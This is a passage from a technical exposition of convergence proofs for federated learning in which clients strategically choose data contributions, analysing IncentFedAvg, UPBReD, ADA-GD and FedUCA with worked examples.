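The two hospitals from the introduction each have a payoff of $12S-S^2$ and a cost of $N_i^2$, with contributions measured in thousands of examples. This gives $F_A=4N_A+2N_B-12$, so $\mu_F=2$ and $L_F=6$. The largest permitted step is $1/18$, so $\rho=17/18$. If A starts at 3 thousand and B at 1 thousand, each moves one ninth of the remaining distance to the equilibrium of 2 thousand every round. A's weight starts at 0.75 and is within 0.0007 of 0.5 after 50 rounds, while the bound guarantees only that it is within 0.02. If both hospitals start at 1 thousand, their weights equal the equilibrium value of 0.5 from the first round, because weights depend only on the ratio of the contributions.

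Let A have the loss $x^2/2$ and B the loss $(x-1)^2/2$, as in the earlier convex example, and let each take one exact step of size 0.1 per round, starting from $x=0$. After 10 rounds the model is at 0.244, whereas it would be at 0.326 if the weights had been equal from the start. After 50 rounds the figures are 0.493 and 0.497, and after 100 rounds both are 0.500. The early error in the weights slows convergence slightly but does not change the limit.

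### How the weight error enters the descent

The proof tracks the weighted average of the clients' copies of the model, $\bar x_k=\sum_ip_ix_{i,k}$, after every local step $k$, although the server computes this average only at the end of a round. Each step changes the average by $-\gamma\bar g_k$, where $\bar g_k$ is the weighted average of the clients' noisy gradients.

Maleki and colleagues prove this for the weights $p_{i,r}$, but their algorithm averages with the newer weights $p_{i,r+1}$. This mismatch is harmless because all copies are equal at the start of a round, so the identity also holds if $p_{i,r+1}$ replaces $p_{i,r}$ throughout the round, and the bound on the newer weights' error is smaller.

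Let $f^*=\sum_ip_i^*f_i$ be the equilibrium-weighted objective. Since it is $L$-smooth, each step lowers it by at least

$$\gamma\,\bar g_k^\top\nabla f^*(\bar x_k)-\tfrac12L\gamma^2\|\bar g_k\|^2.$$

If $\bar g_k$ were exactly $\nabla f^*(\bar x_k)$, the first term would be $\gamma\|\nabla f^*\|^2$. But the clients compute gradients at their own drifting copies, and the server combines them with weights that have not yet settled. To allow for this, the proof gives up half of the squared gradient to cover the drift and a quarter to cover the weight error:

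$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f^*(\bar x_k)^\top\bar g_k\big]\ge\Big(\frac14-m^2\delta_r^2B^2\Big)\|\nabla f^*(\bar x_k)\|^2-m^2\delta_r^2G^2-\frac{mL^2}{2}\bar e_k.$$

Here $\bar e_k$ is the weighted average squared distance of the copies from $\bar x_k$. The constants $G$ and $B$ come from the assumption that the average of the clients' squared gradient norms is at most $G^2+B^2\|\nabla f^*\|^2$ at every model. In the convex example, $G=1/2$ and $B=1$.

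While the weights are far from their settled values, the coefficient of the squared gradient can be negative, in which case the inequality guarantees no progress. For the two hospitals, the coefficient starts at $-0.25$ and increases as $\delta_r$ shrinks. The proof starts at the round $\hat r$ where $17m^2\delta_r^2B^2$ has fallen to 1, which is round 19 in this example. From then on, the coefficient is at least $1/16$ if $\gamma$ is small enough.

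The other weight term, $m^2\delta_r^2G^2$, falls by a factor of $\rho^2$ every round, so it leaves no error floor when the proof averages the inequality over all steps after $\hat r$.

### The theorem for non-convex losses

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each client's loss is $L$-smooth, and $f^*$ has a lower bound $f^*_{\min}$.
- The clients' noisy gradients are right on average and have a variance of at most $\nu^2$.
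- The constants $G$ and $B$ exist, which limits how much the clients' gradients may differ.
- The game is strongly monotone, each client's cost minus payoff is convex in its own contribution, and every client contributes at least one example.

Suppose that training lasts $R$ rounds and that $T=H(R-\hat r)$ local steps remain after round $\hat r$. If $\gamma\le1/(32L)$ and $\gamma\le0.114/(mBHL)$, the model at a random one of those steps satisfies

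$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E\|\nabla f^*\|^2\le{}&\frac{16\,\big(\mathbb E f^*(\hat x_{\hat r})-f^*_{\min}\big)}{\gamma T}+8L\gamma\nu^2+\frac{153}{2}mL^2H^2\gamma^2(\nu^2+mG^2)\\&+16(1+2L\gamma)\,m^2G^2\,\overline{\delta^2},\end{aligned}$$

where $\overline{\delta^2}$ is the average of $\delta_r^2$ over the rounds from $\hat r$ to the end.

The starting term measures how far the loss still had to fall at round $\hat r$, and longer training shrinks it. The noise term depends on the step size but not on the length of training. The drift term grows with the square of the number of local steps, but it shrinks quadratically as the step size is reduced. The last term is the whole effect of the game on training. It is zero if the contributions start at equilibrium. It is also zero if $G=0$, since every client's gradient then vanishes wherever $\nabla f^*$ does.

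With $\gamma=1/\sqrt{RH}$ and $\hat r=R/2$, which ignores the first half of the run, the starting and noise terms fall like $1/\sqrt R$ and the drift term like $1/R$. The table gives the bound for the two hospitals with $H=L=B=1$, $G^2=1/4$, $\nu^2=1$ and a loss still 0.5 above the minimum halfway through the run.

| Rounds | Starting term | Noise | Drift | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.092 | below $10^{-60}$ |
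| 40,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.006 | below $10^{-60}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | below $10^{-60}$ |

Under a companion bound, the contributions' expected squared distance from equilibrium at a random round after $\hat r$ is at most $\|N_0-N^*\|^2$ times the average of $\rho^{2r}$ over those rounds.

### What the game costs in rounds

Suppose we want both the squared gradient and the squared distance from equilibrium to be at most $\varepsilon$. Up to constants, the number of rounds must be at least

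$$\frac{C_1}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for training}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\ln(C_2/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\rho)}\ \text{ for the game.}$$

Training and the game run in the same rounds, so the total needed is the larger of their two round counts. For the two hospitals, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the rounds needed for training by 100 but adds only about 40 to the rounds needed for the game.

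No other algorithm could do fundamentally better on the training side. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that any method using noisy gradients of a smooth non-convex function needs, in the worst case, order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ of them to bring the gradient's norm down to $\varepsilon$, or order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to bring the squared norm down to $\varepsilon$. According to *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), this limit still holds for noise of bounded variance. If the noisy gradients also vary smoothly with the model, better methods need only order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, or $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ for the squared norm, which is still far more than the logarithmic number the game requires.

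The constant in front of the logarithm can be large. At the largest permitted step size, the game needs about $2(L_F/\mu_F)^2$ rounds to reduce the error by a factor of $e$, and smaller steps take longer. If the hospitals adjusted so slowly that $\rho=0.9999$, the guarantee would apply only after about 10,700 rounds. Choosing a good step size requires knowing $\mu_F$ and $L_F$, which depend on every client's payoff and cost.

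For realistic numbers of clients, the limits on the training step size restrict the result more than the game does. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt{RH}$, the condition $\gamma\le0.114/(mBHL)$ requires at least $76.5\,H(mBL)^2$ rounds. Five clients taking 20 local steps each, with $B=L=1$, would need about 38,000 rounds before the theorem applied. Most of this requirement arises because the proof replaces a client's weight with 1 wherever this simplifies the argument.

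The bound also doesn't reflect the benefit of having many clients, because it uses $\nu^2$ for the variance of the averaged gradient. That variance is at most $\nu^2\sum_ip_i^2$, which is $\nu^2/m$ for equal weights. A sharper bound would show another disadvantage of an unequal equilibrium, because a server that gives one client nearly all the weight averages out almost none of the noise.

Since the game doesn't depend on the model, the clients could also play it before training. They would exchange contributions for a few hundred rounds without sending any models, and then run ordinary federated averaging with fixed weights. Ahmadi and Shanbhag's objection to stopping early applies in principle, but each client sends only a few numbers per round, so the hospitals could play enough rounds to reduce the error to almost nothing. Playing the game during training mainly saves the clients from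 deciding when to stop it.

### Convex losses

For convex losses, Maleki and colleagues prove that the loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum after order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The error due to wrong weights requires at most order $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. This is more than the logarithmic bound in the non-convex theorem because the average here includes every round after a fixed early one.

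This theorem does not assume limits on how much the clients' gradients differ, because convexity and smoothness imply them. The resulting constant is

$$B^2=1+\max_i\Big|\frac{1}{mp_i^*}-1\Big|,$$

which is 1 when the equilibrium weights are equal. Among ten clients, one with an equilibrium weight of 0.001 raises it to 100. A client that contributes almost nothing therefore weakens the guarantee for everyone, although it barely affects the model.

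### A game in which nobody reacts

Maleki and colleagues illustrate their theory with a payoff that Murhekar and colleagues also use, the linear or random discovery payoff. Let $q_i$ list the share of each class in client $i$'s data. For every example that any client contributes, client $i$ gains the share that the example's class has in its own data. A client with half its images in one class gains 0.5 from each image of that class, whoever supplies it. On average, its total payoff is

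$$a_i(N)=\sum_j(q_i^\top q_j)\,N_j.$$

Each example costs $\theta_i$. Both payoff and cost are linear, so the game is not strongly monotone, and Maleki and colleagues add a regularising term with a coefficient of $\lambda=0.00001$. If this term is the usual penalty $(\lambda/2)N_i^2$, client $i$'s marginal cost minus its marginal payoff is

$$F_i=\theta_i+\lambda N_i-\|q_i\|^2.$$

A client with half its data in one class and a tenth in each of five others has a marginal payoff of $0.5^2+5\times0.1^2=0.3$. At a cost of 0.2 per example, it contributes until $0.2+0.00001\,N_i=0.3$, which gives 10,000 examples. The other clients' contributions raise its payoff but not the value of its own next example, so it contributes 10,000 whatever they do.

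The clients do not interact strategically in this equilibrium, because each solves a separate problem with one variable. Here $\mu_F=L_F=\lambda$. The largest permitted step, 100,000, takes every client to its equilibrium in one round, while the theorem guarantees only that the distance to equilibrium halves. The paper's main experiments with neural networks use this payoff, so they test training with changing weights but not how clients adjust to one another.

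The payoff also favours clients with narrow data. At the same cost of 0.2, a client with only one class has a marginal payoff of 1 and would contribute 80,000 examples if it had them. A client with equal shares of ten classes has a marginal payoff of 0.1 and would contribute the minimum. Because $\|q_i\|^2$ measures only how concentrated a client's own data are, a client gets no extra reward for supplying a class that the others lack. Maleki and colleagues nevertheless write that clients with more informative or complementary data receive higher marginal payoffs.

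### Choosing among several equilibria

Samadi and Yousefian (2023) note in *Improved guarantees for optimal Nash equilibrium seeking and bilevel variational inequalities* that no algorithm appears able to compute all the equilibria of a game, so when there are many, the clients cannot list them and pick the best. IncentFedAvg instead uses a welfare loss $h(N)$, which is lowest at the preferred equilibrium. In round $r$, each client adds $\lambda_r\,\partial h/\partial N_i$ to $F_i$ before adjusting its contribution. Because $\lambda_r$ shrinks to zero, this term influences which equilibrium the clients reach without permanently moving them away from the set of equilibria.

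In the earlier game with flat prices, any split of 1,000 examples is an equilibrium. With $h=(N_1^2+N_2^2)/2$, each client behaves as if its examples had a slightly rising cost, and only the even split of 500 each can last. The payoffs change both contributions by the same amount, so only the term from $h$ affects the difference between them, multiplying it by $1-\tilde\gamma_r\lambda_r$ in round $r$.

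The difference vanishes only if the sum of $\tilde\gamma_r\lambda_r$ over all rounds is infinite, which is one of the conditions Maleki and colleagues impose. In their simulation, $\tilde\gamma_r$ falls like $r^{-1/2}$ and $\lambda_r$ like $r^{-1/4}$. If the product starts at 0.1, the difference takes about 1,900 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value and about 23,000 to fall to a hundredth. In a strongly monotone game, a hundredfold reduction takes only twice as long as a tenfold one.

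For this scheme, Maleki and colleagues bound how far a weighted average of the contributions is from equilibrium and how much its welfare loss can exceed the best. With these step sizes, both bounds fall roughly like $\log R/R^{1/4}$, so making them ten times smaller takes more than 10,000 times as many rounds. Samadi and Yousefian reach a rate of $1/\sqrt R$ with an extragradient method, which takes a trial step and then uses the gradient at that point for the real step. In federated learning, this method would require clients to exchange contributions twice per round.

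The proven rates are faster if the equilibria are weakly sharp, meaning that the clients' marginal payoffs oppose any move away from the equilibrium set with at least a fixed positive strength. This condition fails in the flat-price game, where marginal payoffs are zero at every equilibrium strictly within the limits.

The theorem on training is weaker still. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a small enough step size, the expected squared gradient eventually falls to $\varepsilon$ or below, but the theorem does not give the number of rounds this takes. It also assumes that the contributions $N_r$ converge. The server weights the copies by the latest contributions, but the bounds above cover only the average over rounds, which can converge even when the contributions do not, as when a contribution alternates between 400 and 600.

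A standard argument can replace this assumption if $h$ is strongly convex and smooth. For each value of $\lambda_r$, the adjusted game has a single equilibrium, which moves by an amount of order $1/r$ between rounds. Each round, the clients close a fraction of order $r^{-3/4}$ of their distance from this equilibrium, which is enough for the distance to shrink to zero. The equilibrium itself approaches the preferred one as $\lambda_r$ vanishes.

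The simulation of this scheme does not test the equilibrium selection. It uses the linear payoff without the penalty, so a client contributes its maximum if its marginal payoff exceeds its cost and its minimum if its marginal payoff is below its cost. The equilibrium is therefore unique unless some client's marginal payoff exactly equals its cost, and repeated runs would agree even without a welfare term. The chosen welfare function, $\log(1+e^S)$, also rises with the total contribution, so minimising it would favour equilibria with less data, the opposite of what Maleki and colleagues intend.

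### Where the assumptions bind

The proof of the bound on the number of rounds assumes that the loss is bounded above, and uses this to limit the loss halfway through the run. Cross-entropy, which Maleki and colleagues use in their experiments, grows without limit as a network assigns less probability to the right answer. The assumption is probably unnecessary. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt{RH}$, noise can raise the loss by only about $L\nu^2/4$ over the first half of the run, so the starting loss limits the loss halfway.

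Monotonicity is a more serious restriction. If client 2 in the flat-price game values accuracy twice as much as client 1, the sum in the definition of monotonicity is about $-0.0017$ for the contributions (400, 600) and (700, 400), so the game is not monotone and neither theorem covers it. Halving client 2's payoff and price would restore monotonicity, but client 2 would then have to adjust its contribution in steps half as long.

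The proof also treats each loss $f_i$ as fixed, so the amount of data a client uses matters only through the client's weight. This fits the algorithm, since clients draw a fresh subset every round and their gradients are therefore right on average (exactly so for the first local step). But a hospital that uses a random half of its records each round will have used almost all of them after ten rounds, so it avoids very little labelling or exposure of records. If it kept the same half throughout, it would label and expose only that half, but its gradients would no longer match the fixed loss in the proof.

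The theorem does not bound the distance between the trained model and the one that full data would give. Suppose two clients hold 30,000 examples each, with the linear payoff, the penalty and a cost of 0.2. Client 1 has the mix of classes described above and uses 10,000 examples. Client 2 has two equally common classes, so its marginal payoff is 0.5, and it uses all 30,000. Client 2's weight is then 0.75 instead of 0.5. With the losses of the convex example, this moves the model as far as the false report did in that example and raises the average loss over all 60,000 examples by a quarter, even though both clients reported honestly.

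The theorem applies to clients that follow the adjustment rule in step 4 and report the result truthfully. Even an honest client may prefer another rule if it can foresee how the others will respond. If hospital A holds its contribution at 1.2 thousand, B's adjustments take it to 2.4 thousand. A's payoff minus cost is then 28.8, compared with 28 at the Nash equilibrium, because B does more of the work. The weights settle at one third and two thirds, and training converges to a model for these weights rather than the equilibrium ones.

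In the convex example, A's manoeuvre moves the model from 0.5 to 0.667 and raises A's loss from 0.125 to 0.222. A hospital that looked at the model would notice this and might start contributing more. But every payoff in this theory, including $12S-S^2$ here, depends only on how much data is contributed, so A keeps contributing 1.2 thousand however badly the model serves its patients.

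## Convergence proofs when clients react to the model

A hospital that judges the model by how well it serves its own patients will value it differently as training goes on, and will change its contribution. This changes the aggregation weights, so the server trains the next model towards a different objective. The clients cannot settle the contribution game before training, because the game depends on a model that has not been trained yet.

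### One loop, several resting points

In the convex example, client 1 has the loss $x^2/2$, client 2 has the loss $(x-1)^2/2$, and training moves the model towards client 2's weight. Suppose that a client's contribution halves for every 0.1 that its loss rises, because a model that serves it badly is worth less to it. The ratio of the weights is then

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}=2^{10(f_1-f_2)}=2^{10x-5}.$$

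At $x=0.5$ the weights are equal and the model does not move. At 0.51, the model serves client 2 slightly better, so client 2 contributes more, and its weight of 0.517 pulls the model further toward it. Training ends at 0.96, where client 1 has a weight of 4%. If the model starts just below 0.5, it ends at 0.04 instead. If contributions halve only for every 0.2 of loss, the reaction is too weak to sustain the drift and the model returns to 0.5. It also returns to 0.5, given small enough steps, if badly served clients contribute more to pull the model back.

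The weights in this example are $p_i=e^{-kf_i}/\sum_je^{-kf_j}$ with $k=6.9$. They are the derivatives, with respect to the losses $f_i$, of

$$\Phi=-\frac1k\log\sum_je^{-kf_j},$$

so $\sum_ip_i\nabla f_i=\nabla\Phi$. Training is therefore gradient descent on $\Phi$, a smoothed version of the lowest loss among the clients. Both clients' losses are convex, but $\Phi$ has two minima, at 0.04 and 0.96. If the losses are smooth and have bounded gradients, $\Phi$ is smooth too, and training approaches one of its stationary points even when the losses are non-convex.

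This works because client 1's loss affects client 2's weight exactly as much as client 2's loss affects client 1's weight, the same symmetry that makes a game a potential game. Real clients may react asymmetrically, and then training may not lower any single function.

### UPBReD: contributions and model move together

*Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too* (Doshi, Kesari and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence without this symmetry if the reactions are weak. Client $i$'s payoff $u_i$ is the value $v_i(x,N)$ it gets from the model $x$ and the contributions $N$, minus its cost. Each round of the paper's algorithm, UPBReD (Updated Parameter Best Response Dynamics), proceeds as follows.

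1. The server sends out the model $x_t$ and the list of contributions $N_t$.
2. Each client moves its contribution a small step in the direction that raises $u_i$, treating the model and the other contributions as fixed.
3. Each client also computes the gradient of $v_i$ with respect to the model, and sends it to the server with its new contribution.
4. The server moves the model by $\eta$ times the plain average of these gradients.

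The server therefore gives every client a weight of $1/m$. Contributions influence training through the value functions, so any weighting by data would have to be included in those functions.

At a resting point, no client wants to change its contribution given the model, and no change in the model raises the clients' average value given the contributions. The server is in effect an extra player whose payoff is that average value. The clients in this equilibrium are short-sighted, because none considers how its contribution will affect later models.

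The convergence theorem rests on these conditions:

- With the model fixed, the contribution game is strongly monotone with constant $\lambda$.
- With the contributions fixed, the clients' average value is strongly concave in the model with constant $\tilde\lambda$.
- A change in the model changes the clients' marginal payoffs at a rate of at most $P$, and a change in contributions changes the gradient of the average value at a rate of at most $\tilde P$.
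- The feedback is weak, in the sense that $\lambda>\tilde P$ and $\tilde\lambda>P$.

If all other second derivatives are bounded too and the steps are small enough, the clients' marginal payoffs and the model's gradient shrink together at a geometric rate.

The condition of weak feedback depends on the units. Counting examples in thousands instead of singly multiplies $\lambda$ by a million and both $P$ and $\tilde P$ by a thousand. Some choice of unit satisfies both inequalities exactly when

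$$\frac{P}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\tilde P}{\tilde\lambda}<1.$$

The first fraction bounds how far the clients' preferred contributions move when the model moves by one unit. The second bounds how far the best model moves when contributions move by one unit. If their product is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time the clients and the model respond to each other. In the two-client example, the corresponding product is 1.7 when contributions halve with every 0.1 of loss, and 0.87 when they halve with every 0.2. The theorem's condition does not depend on the direction of the reaction, so it also excludes strong reactions that would pull the model back to the middle.

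The convergence proof also shows that an equilibrium exists. The steps shrink geometrically, so the contributions and the model move a finite total distance and approach a limit, where both gradients are zero. Nash's classical existence theorem would not be enough here, because it guarantees only an equilibrium in which clients may randomize their contributions. Replacing a random contribution with its average can change a client's payoff unless the payoff is linear in the contribution. With the earlier value of $1-100/S$ and 1,000 examples from the other client, using either 0 or 1,000 examples with equal probability gives an average value of 0.925, while always using 500 gives 0.933.

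Assuming strong concavity in the model rules out neural networks. The permitted step size is also tiny, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of parameters. For the network of 1.25 million parameters that Doshi and colleagues train on images, the limit is about $10^{-12}$ divided by the bound on second derivatives. They call this an artefact of the theory, which is fair because it comes from bounding every second derivative separately.

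The choice of value function creates a bigger gap between the theorem and the experiments. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a client can use minus the model's loss on its own data. That value depends only on the model, so with the model held fixed, contributing another example doesn't change it, and the client would contribute as little as possible. In their experiments, clients instead estimate the benefit of more data from how much a local training step changes their loss, a rule the theorem does not describe.

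### A poor equilibrium that is not an equilibrium

Doshi and colleagues give an example to show that UPBReD can stop short of full contribution. Two clients train a model with two parameters, each can contribute up to 5 units of data, and both have the value

$$v=1-\frac{(1-x_1)^2+(2-x_2)^2}{N_1+N_2}.$$

A unit of contribution costs 0.04 for client 1 and 0.02 for client 2. The best model is $(1,2)$, where the clients' values add up to 2. According to the paper, UPBReD instead converges to $(0.5,1.5)$ with contributions of 0 and 5, and the values then add up to 1.8.

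The contributions are an equilibrium for that model, since one more unit is worth 0.02 to each client. But the gradient of the average value is 0.2 in each parameter, so the next step moves the model towards $(1,2)$. As the model gets closer, data lose their value and client 2 cuts back as well. If training starts at the best model with full contributions, the model never moves. With the paper's step size of 0.25, client 1's contribution reaches zero after 500 rounds and client 2's after 1,000.

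The example fails because a perfect model needs no data. Adding 0.5 to the numerator of the fraction fixes the example. The model now settles at $(1,2)$, where client 2 contributes 5 units and client 1 contributes nothing. The values again add up to 1.8, compared with 1.9 if both clients contribute everything. So the equilibrium can fall short of full contribution, as Doshi and colleagues argue.

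But their measure of welfare leaves out the clients' costs. After costs, the two clients together have 1.7 at this equilibrium, compared with 1.6 at full contribution, and no other split does better. Free-riding therefore produces the best outcome in the repaired example. The theorem covers neither version, because this is another flat-price game that is not strongly monotone.

### Payments that switch off the feedback

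The two-phase version, 2P-UPBReD, makes every client contribute all its data by adding a transfer to its payoff:

$$t_i=\beta\Big(N_i-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}N_j\Big).$$

Clients that contribute more than the average of the others receive money, and the rest pay. The transfers always add up to zero, so the scheme is budget balanced.

Suppose one more example never raises a client's cost by more than $\zeta$ and never lowers its value by more than $\tau$. If $\beta>\zeta+\tau$, every client gains from each additional example, regardless of the model and what the other clients do. In the first phase, the model stays fixed while the clients raise their contributions to the maximum. In the second, the contributions stay fixed and the server trains by ordinary gradient descent on the clients' average value.

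Doshi and colleagues prove that the second phase converges to the best model at a geometric rate if the average loss is smooth and strongly convex. Only the model changes in this phase, so the basic descent inequality also covers non-convex losses, for which the average squared gradient falls as $1/T$. The proof is simple because the payments are large enough to outweigh any client's reaction to the model.

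In the repaired example, $\beta$ has to exceed 0.04. Both clients then contribute 5 units, so neither pays the other. Client 1's payoff after costs falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and client 2's rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If client 1 has only one unit of data and $\beta$ is 0.05, it contributes that unit and still pays 0.20 to client 2, which leaves it with 0.68. A small hospital could therefore owe money even if it contributes all its data, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would want to join. A larger $\beta$ shortens the first phase but increases these transfers.

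Murhekar and colleagues designed another budget-balanced payment scheme to maximise the clients' welfare. *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents one that matches each client's payoff to what it adds to the collaboration. Doshi and colleagues also describe a variant of UPBReD that pays clients to report truthfully, but its payments are not budget-balanced.

### Clients that leave once they are satisfied

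A client that reacts by quitting changes the weights abruptly. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, considered a government agency that recruits several dozen hospitals to train a model. Each hospital bears a cost for every round and gets a fixed benefit once the model's loss on its own patients is at most $\varepsilon$. A hospital therefore leaves for good, taking its data with it, as soon as it receives a model that meets its target. The server cannot take back a model it has already sent.

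A client's departure does no harm if every model that satisfies the remaining clients also satisfies the one that left, as happens when the remaining clients' data cover everything in the departing client's data. Otherwise, further training may undo what the departing client gained. In a simulation that trained a neural network on images, average accuracy fell from about 46% to 22% as clients left.

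A simplified version of one of their examples shows why a plain average cannot prevent this. The model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Client 1's loss is $b$ and client 2's loss is $a-b$, and neither loss can go below zero. Training starts at $(2,1)$, where both losses are 1. The model $(0,0)$ would satisfy both clients.

Client 1's gradient is $(0,1)$ and client 2's is $(1,-1)$, so their average is $(0.5,0)$ and the model moves to the left. Client 2's loss falls while client 1's stays at 1. At $(1,1)$ client 2 is satisfied and leaves. The server now follows client 1's gradient alone, which takes the model down to $(1,0)$. Client 1's loss is then 0, but client 2's is back at 1.

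Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have solved this problem, because the model would move in a straight line to $(0,0)$ and both losses would reach zero together. But the right weights depend on how far each client is from its target. If client 2's loss were $a-b+1$, the gradients would be the same, but the weights would have to be 0.57 and 0.43. Han and colleagues show that for any starting point and any schedule of steps, equal weights fail on some problem of this kind.

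No choice of aggregation weights helps if training starts at certain models that already satisfy one client but not the other. The satisfied client leaves at once, and the other client's gradients contain no information about what the first one needed.

### Keeping every client just short of its target

The algorithm of Han and colleagues, ADA-GD, changes the direction of training when a client is about to leave. Each round goes as follows.

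1. Every client sends its loss and its gradient.
2. The server predicts which clients might reach their target with the next step, using the size of each client's gradient and a safety margin $\delta$.
3. If no client is close, the server takes an ordinary step on the average loss.
4. If some are close, it adds up the gradients of the other clients, removes every component that lies along the gradients of the close ones, and steps in the direction that remains.
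5. If all clients are close, it stops and returns the model.

In the example, the server detects at about $(1,1)$ that client 2 is close to its target loss. It removes the component of client 1's gradient along $(1,-1)$, which leaves $(0.5,0.5)$. The model then moves diagonally towards $(0,0)$, and client 1's loss falls while client 2's stays just above its target.

The direction $(0.5,0.5)$ equals client 1's gradient plus half of client 2's, so the server in effect weights the clients 2/3 and 1/3. When two clients' gradients point in similar directions, the same calculation gives the satisfied client a negative weight. Helping the other client would also lower the satisfied client's loss, and the server cancels that improvement to keep the satisfied client in the federation. Clients have a reason to stay because the server withholds a good model until all of them can have it.

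Han and colleagues prove that no client leaves and that the final average loss is at most $\varepsilon+3\delta$. The theorem assumes the following:

- All losses are convex and smooth, and their gradients are bounded.
- One model gives every client a loss of zero.
- At every other model, the clients' non-zero gradients are linearly independent, so no client's gradient is a combination of the others'.
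- The clients compute exact gradients and take one step per round, and training starts at a model that satisfies nobody.

If two clients' gradients become parallel, the server may have no direction that helps one without satisfying the other. Han and colleagues construct such a case, in which small steps must pass through one client's acceptable region before reaching the other's.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, because the proof follows training through several phases and the usual argument does not carry over from one to the next. This matters for clients' decision to take part, because they spend resources in every round and the final model may not be worth it if training takes too long. Han and colleagues leave the rate, noisy gradients and non-convex losses as open questions. They also note that the earlier algorithm Blum and colleagues used to slow down clients near their target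 has no convergence analysis for clients whose data differ.

### Weights as a reward for taking part

In FedUCA, a method by Yashwanth and colleagues, clients leave because the shared model performs worse for them than their own models. The server tries to keep them by adjusting their aggregation weights instead of paying them.

For this, the server needs an estimate of how useful the shared model would be to each client at different weights. Each client computes its estimate in four steps, without seeing any other client's model.

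1. The server sends the shared model $x$ and the weight $p_i$ that the client had in it.
2. The client subtracts its own part. If its last model was $x_i$, the rest of the federation amounts to $x_{-i}=(x-p_ix_i)/(1-p_i)$.
3. The client trains, which gives it a new model $x_i'$. It mixes the two as $(1-r)x_{-i}+rx_i'$ for many values of $r$ between 0 and 1, and measures the accuracy of each mixture on data that it kept aside.
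4. It fits the curve $u_i(r)=-a_ir^2+b_ir+c_i$ to these accuracies and sends the server the three coefficients, along with the lowest accuracy it would accept.

Suppose a client's threshold is the accuracy of its own new model, $u_i(1)$. A parabola is symmetric about its peak, so a client whose best weight is $r^*$ accepts only weights above $2r^*-1$. For example, a client whose best weight is 0.6 accepts any weight above 0.2. A client whose best weight is below 0.5 accepts any weight.

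Clients can demand more weight in total than the server can give. Ten clients that each need more than 0.2 need more than 2 in total, but the weights add up to 1. The server therefore allows each client a shortfall and minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls. If the ten clients are identical, each gets a weight of 0.1, which is too little for any of them, whereas a weight of 0.25 for each of four clients would have kept those four. Minimising squared shortfalls spreads the total shortfall evenly, which is a poor way to maximise the number of clients that stay. If nobody would take part, a fallback rule picks one client at random and gives it a weight it will accept.

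### What the mixing adds

The server randomly draws $n$ probabilities $s_1,\dots,s_n$, five by default, and solves this problem for $n$ candidate lists of weights instead of one. Client $i$'s average usefulness over the lists, $\sum_js_ju_i(r_i^j)$, must reach its threshold. The server then announces and uses the average weight $p_i=\sum_js_jr_i^j$ rather than picking one of the lists at random.

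Because the curves are concave, $u_i(p_i)\ge\sum_js_ju_i(r_i^j)$, so a client is better off with the average weight than the server's calculation suggests. Yashwanth and colleagues call the difference a surplus and argue that it keeps clients in the federation, but it only measures how far the server's calculation underestimates $u_i(p_i)$. The server could announce the weights $p_i$ directly and every client would be just as well off. Solving for a single list can therefore never give a larger sum of squared shortfalls than averaging several lists.

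The candidate lists differ only because of an extra constraint, which requires the unweighted average of each client's weights over the lists to be $1/m$. Without it, making all the lists equal to their average would be at least as good, and the surplus would be zero. The constraint also limits what the server can offer. With ten clients and two lists with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a client's two weights must add up to 0.2, so its expected weight is at most 0.18. With equal probabilities, every client's expected weight is exactly 0.1.

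In the experiments, five lists nevertheless kept more clients than one list did (53% against 29% on CIFAR-10). The extra constraint, which keeps the weights closer to equal, probably explains this better than the surplus does. When the researchers made the probabilities almost equal, which forces all weights close to $1/m$ and removes nearly all the surplus, participation was still about 49%.

Plain federated averaging also used equal weights, and only about 11% of its clients took part. Its clients decided by comparing the model they received with their own, while FedUCA's clients used their fitted curves, which Yashwanth and colleagues acknowledge are somewhat optimistic. Much of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from how clients decide rather than from their weights.

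Drawing one list at random could help if the curves were not concave. For example, a hospital that can use the model only above some accuracy threshold might prefer a 50% chance of a weight of 0.4, and otherwise 0, to a guaranteed weight of 0.2. FedUCA assumes concave curves, which excludes the cases where a lottery would help.

The method also assumes that clients report their thresholds honestly. When Yashwanth and colleagues simulated all clients overstating their thresholds by 10%, almost none took part. One client could still gain by overstating alone, because a higher reported threshold gives it a larger shortfall, and the server then gives it more weight at the others' expense. For example, a client with a weight of 0.1 gains from the extra weight if its best weight is 0.6.

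### Two errors that do not vanish

The convergence theorem for FedUCA covers smooth non-convex losses. It bounds the average squared gradient of the intended objective $f^*=\sum_ip_i^*f_i$ by the sum of five terms:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla f^*(x_t)\|^2\le E_{\text{init}}+E_{\text{var}}+E_{\text{drift}}+E_{\text{agg}}+E_{\text{sys}}.$$

The terms for the starting point, the noise and the drift fall like $1/\sqrt T$ or $1/T$. The other two remain no matter how long training lasts.

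$E_{\text{agg}}$ is the error from using weights $p^t$ in round $t$ instead of the intended weights $p^*$. It is proportional to the average squared distance $\|p^t-p^*\|^2$. Here the server deviates from the intended weights deliberately, to keep clients participating. If $\sigma_g^2$ bounds the squared difference between a client's gradient and the intended one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the squared error in the training direction by $m\sigma_g^2\|p^t-p^*\|^2$.

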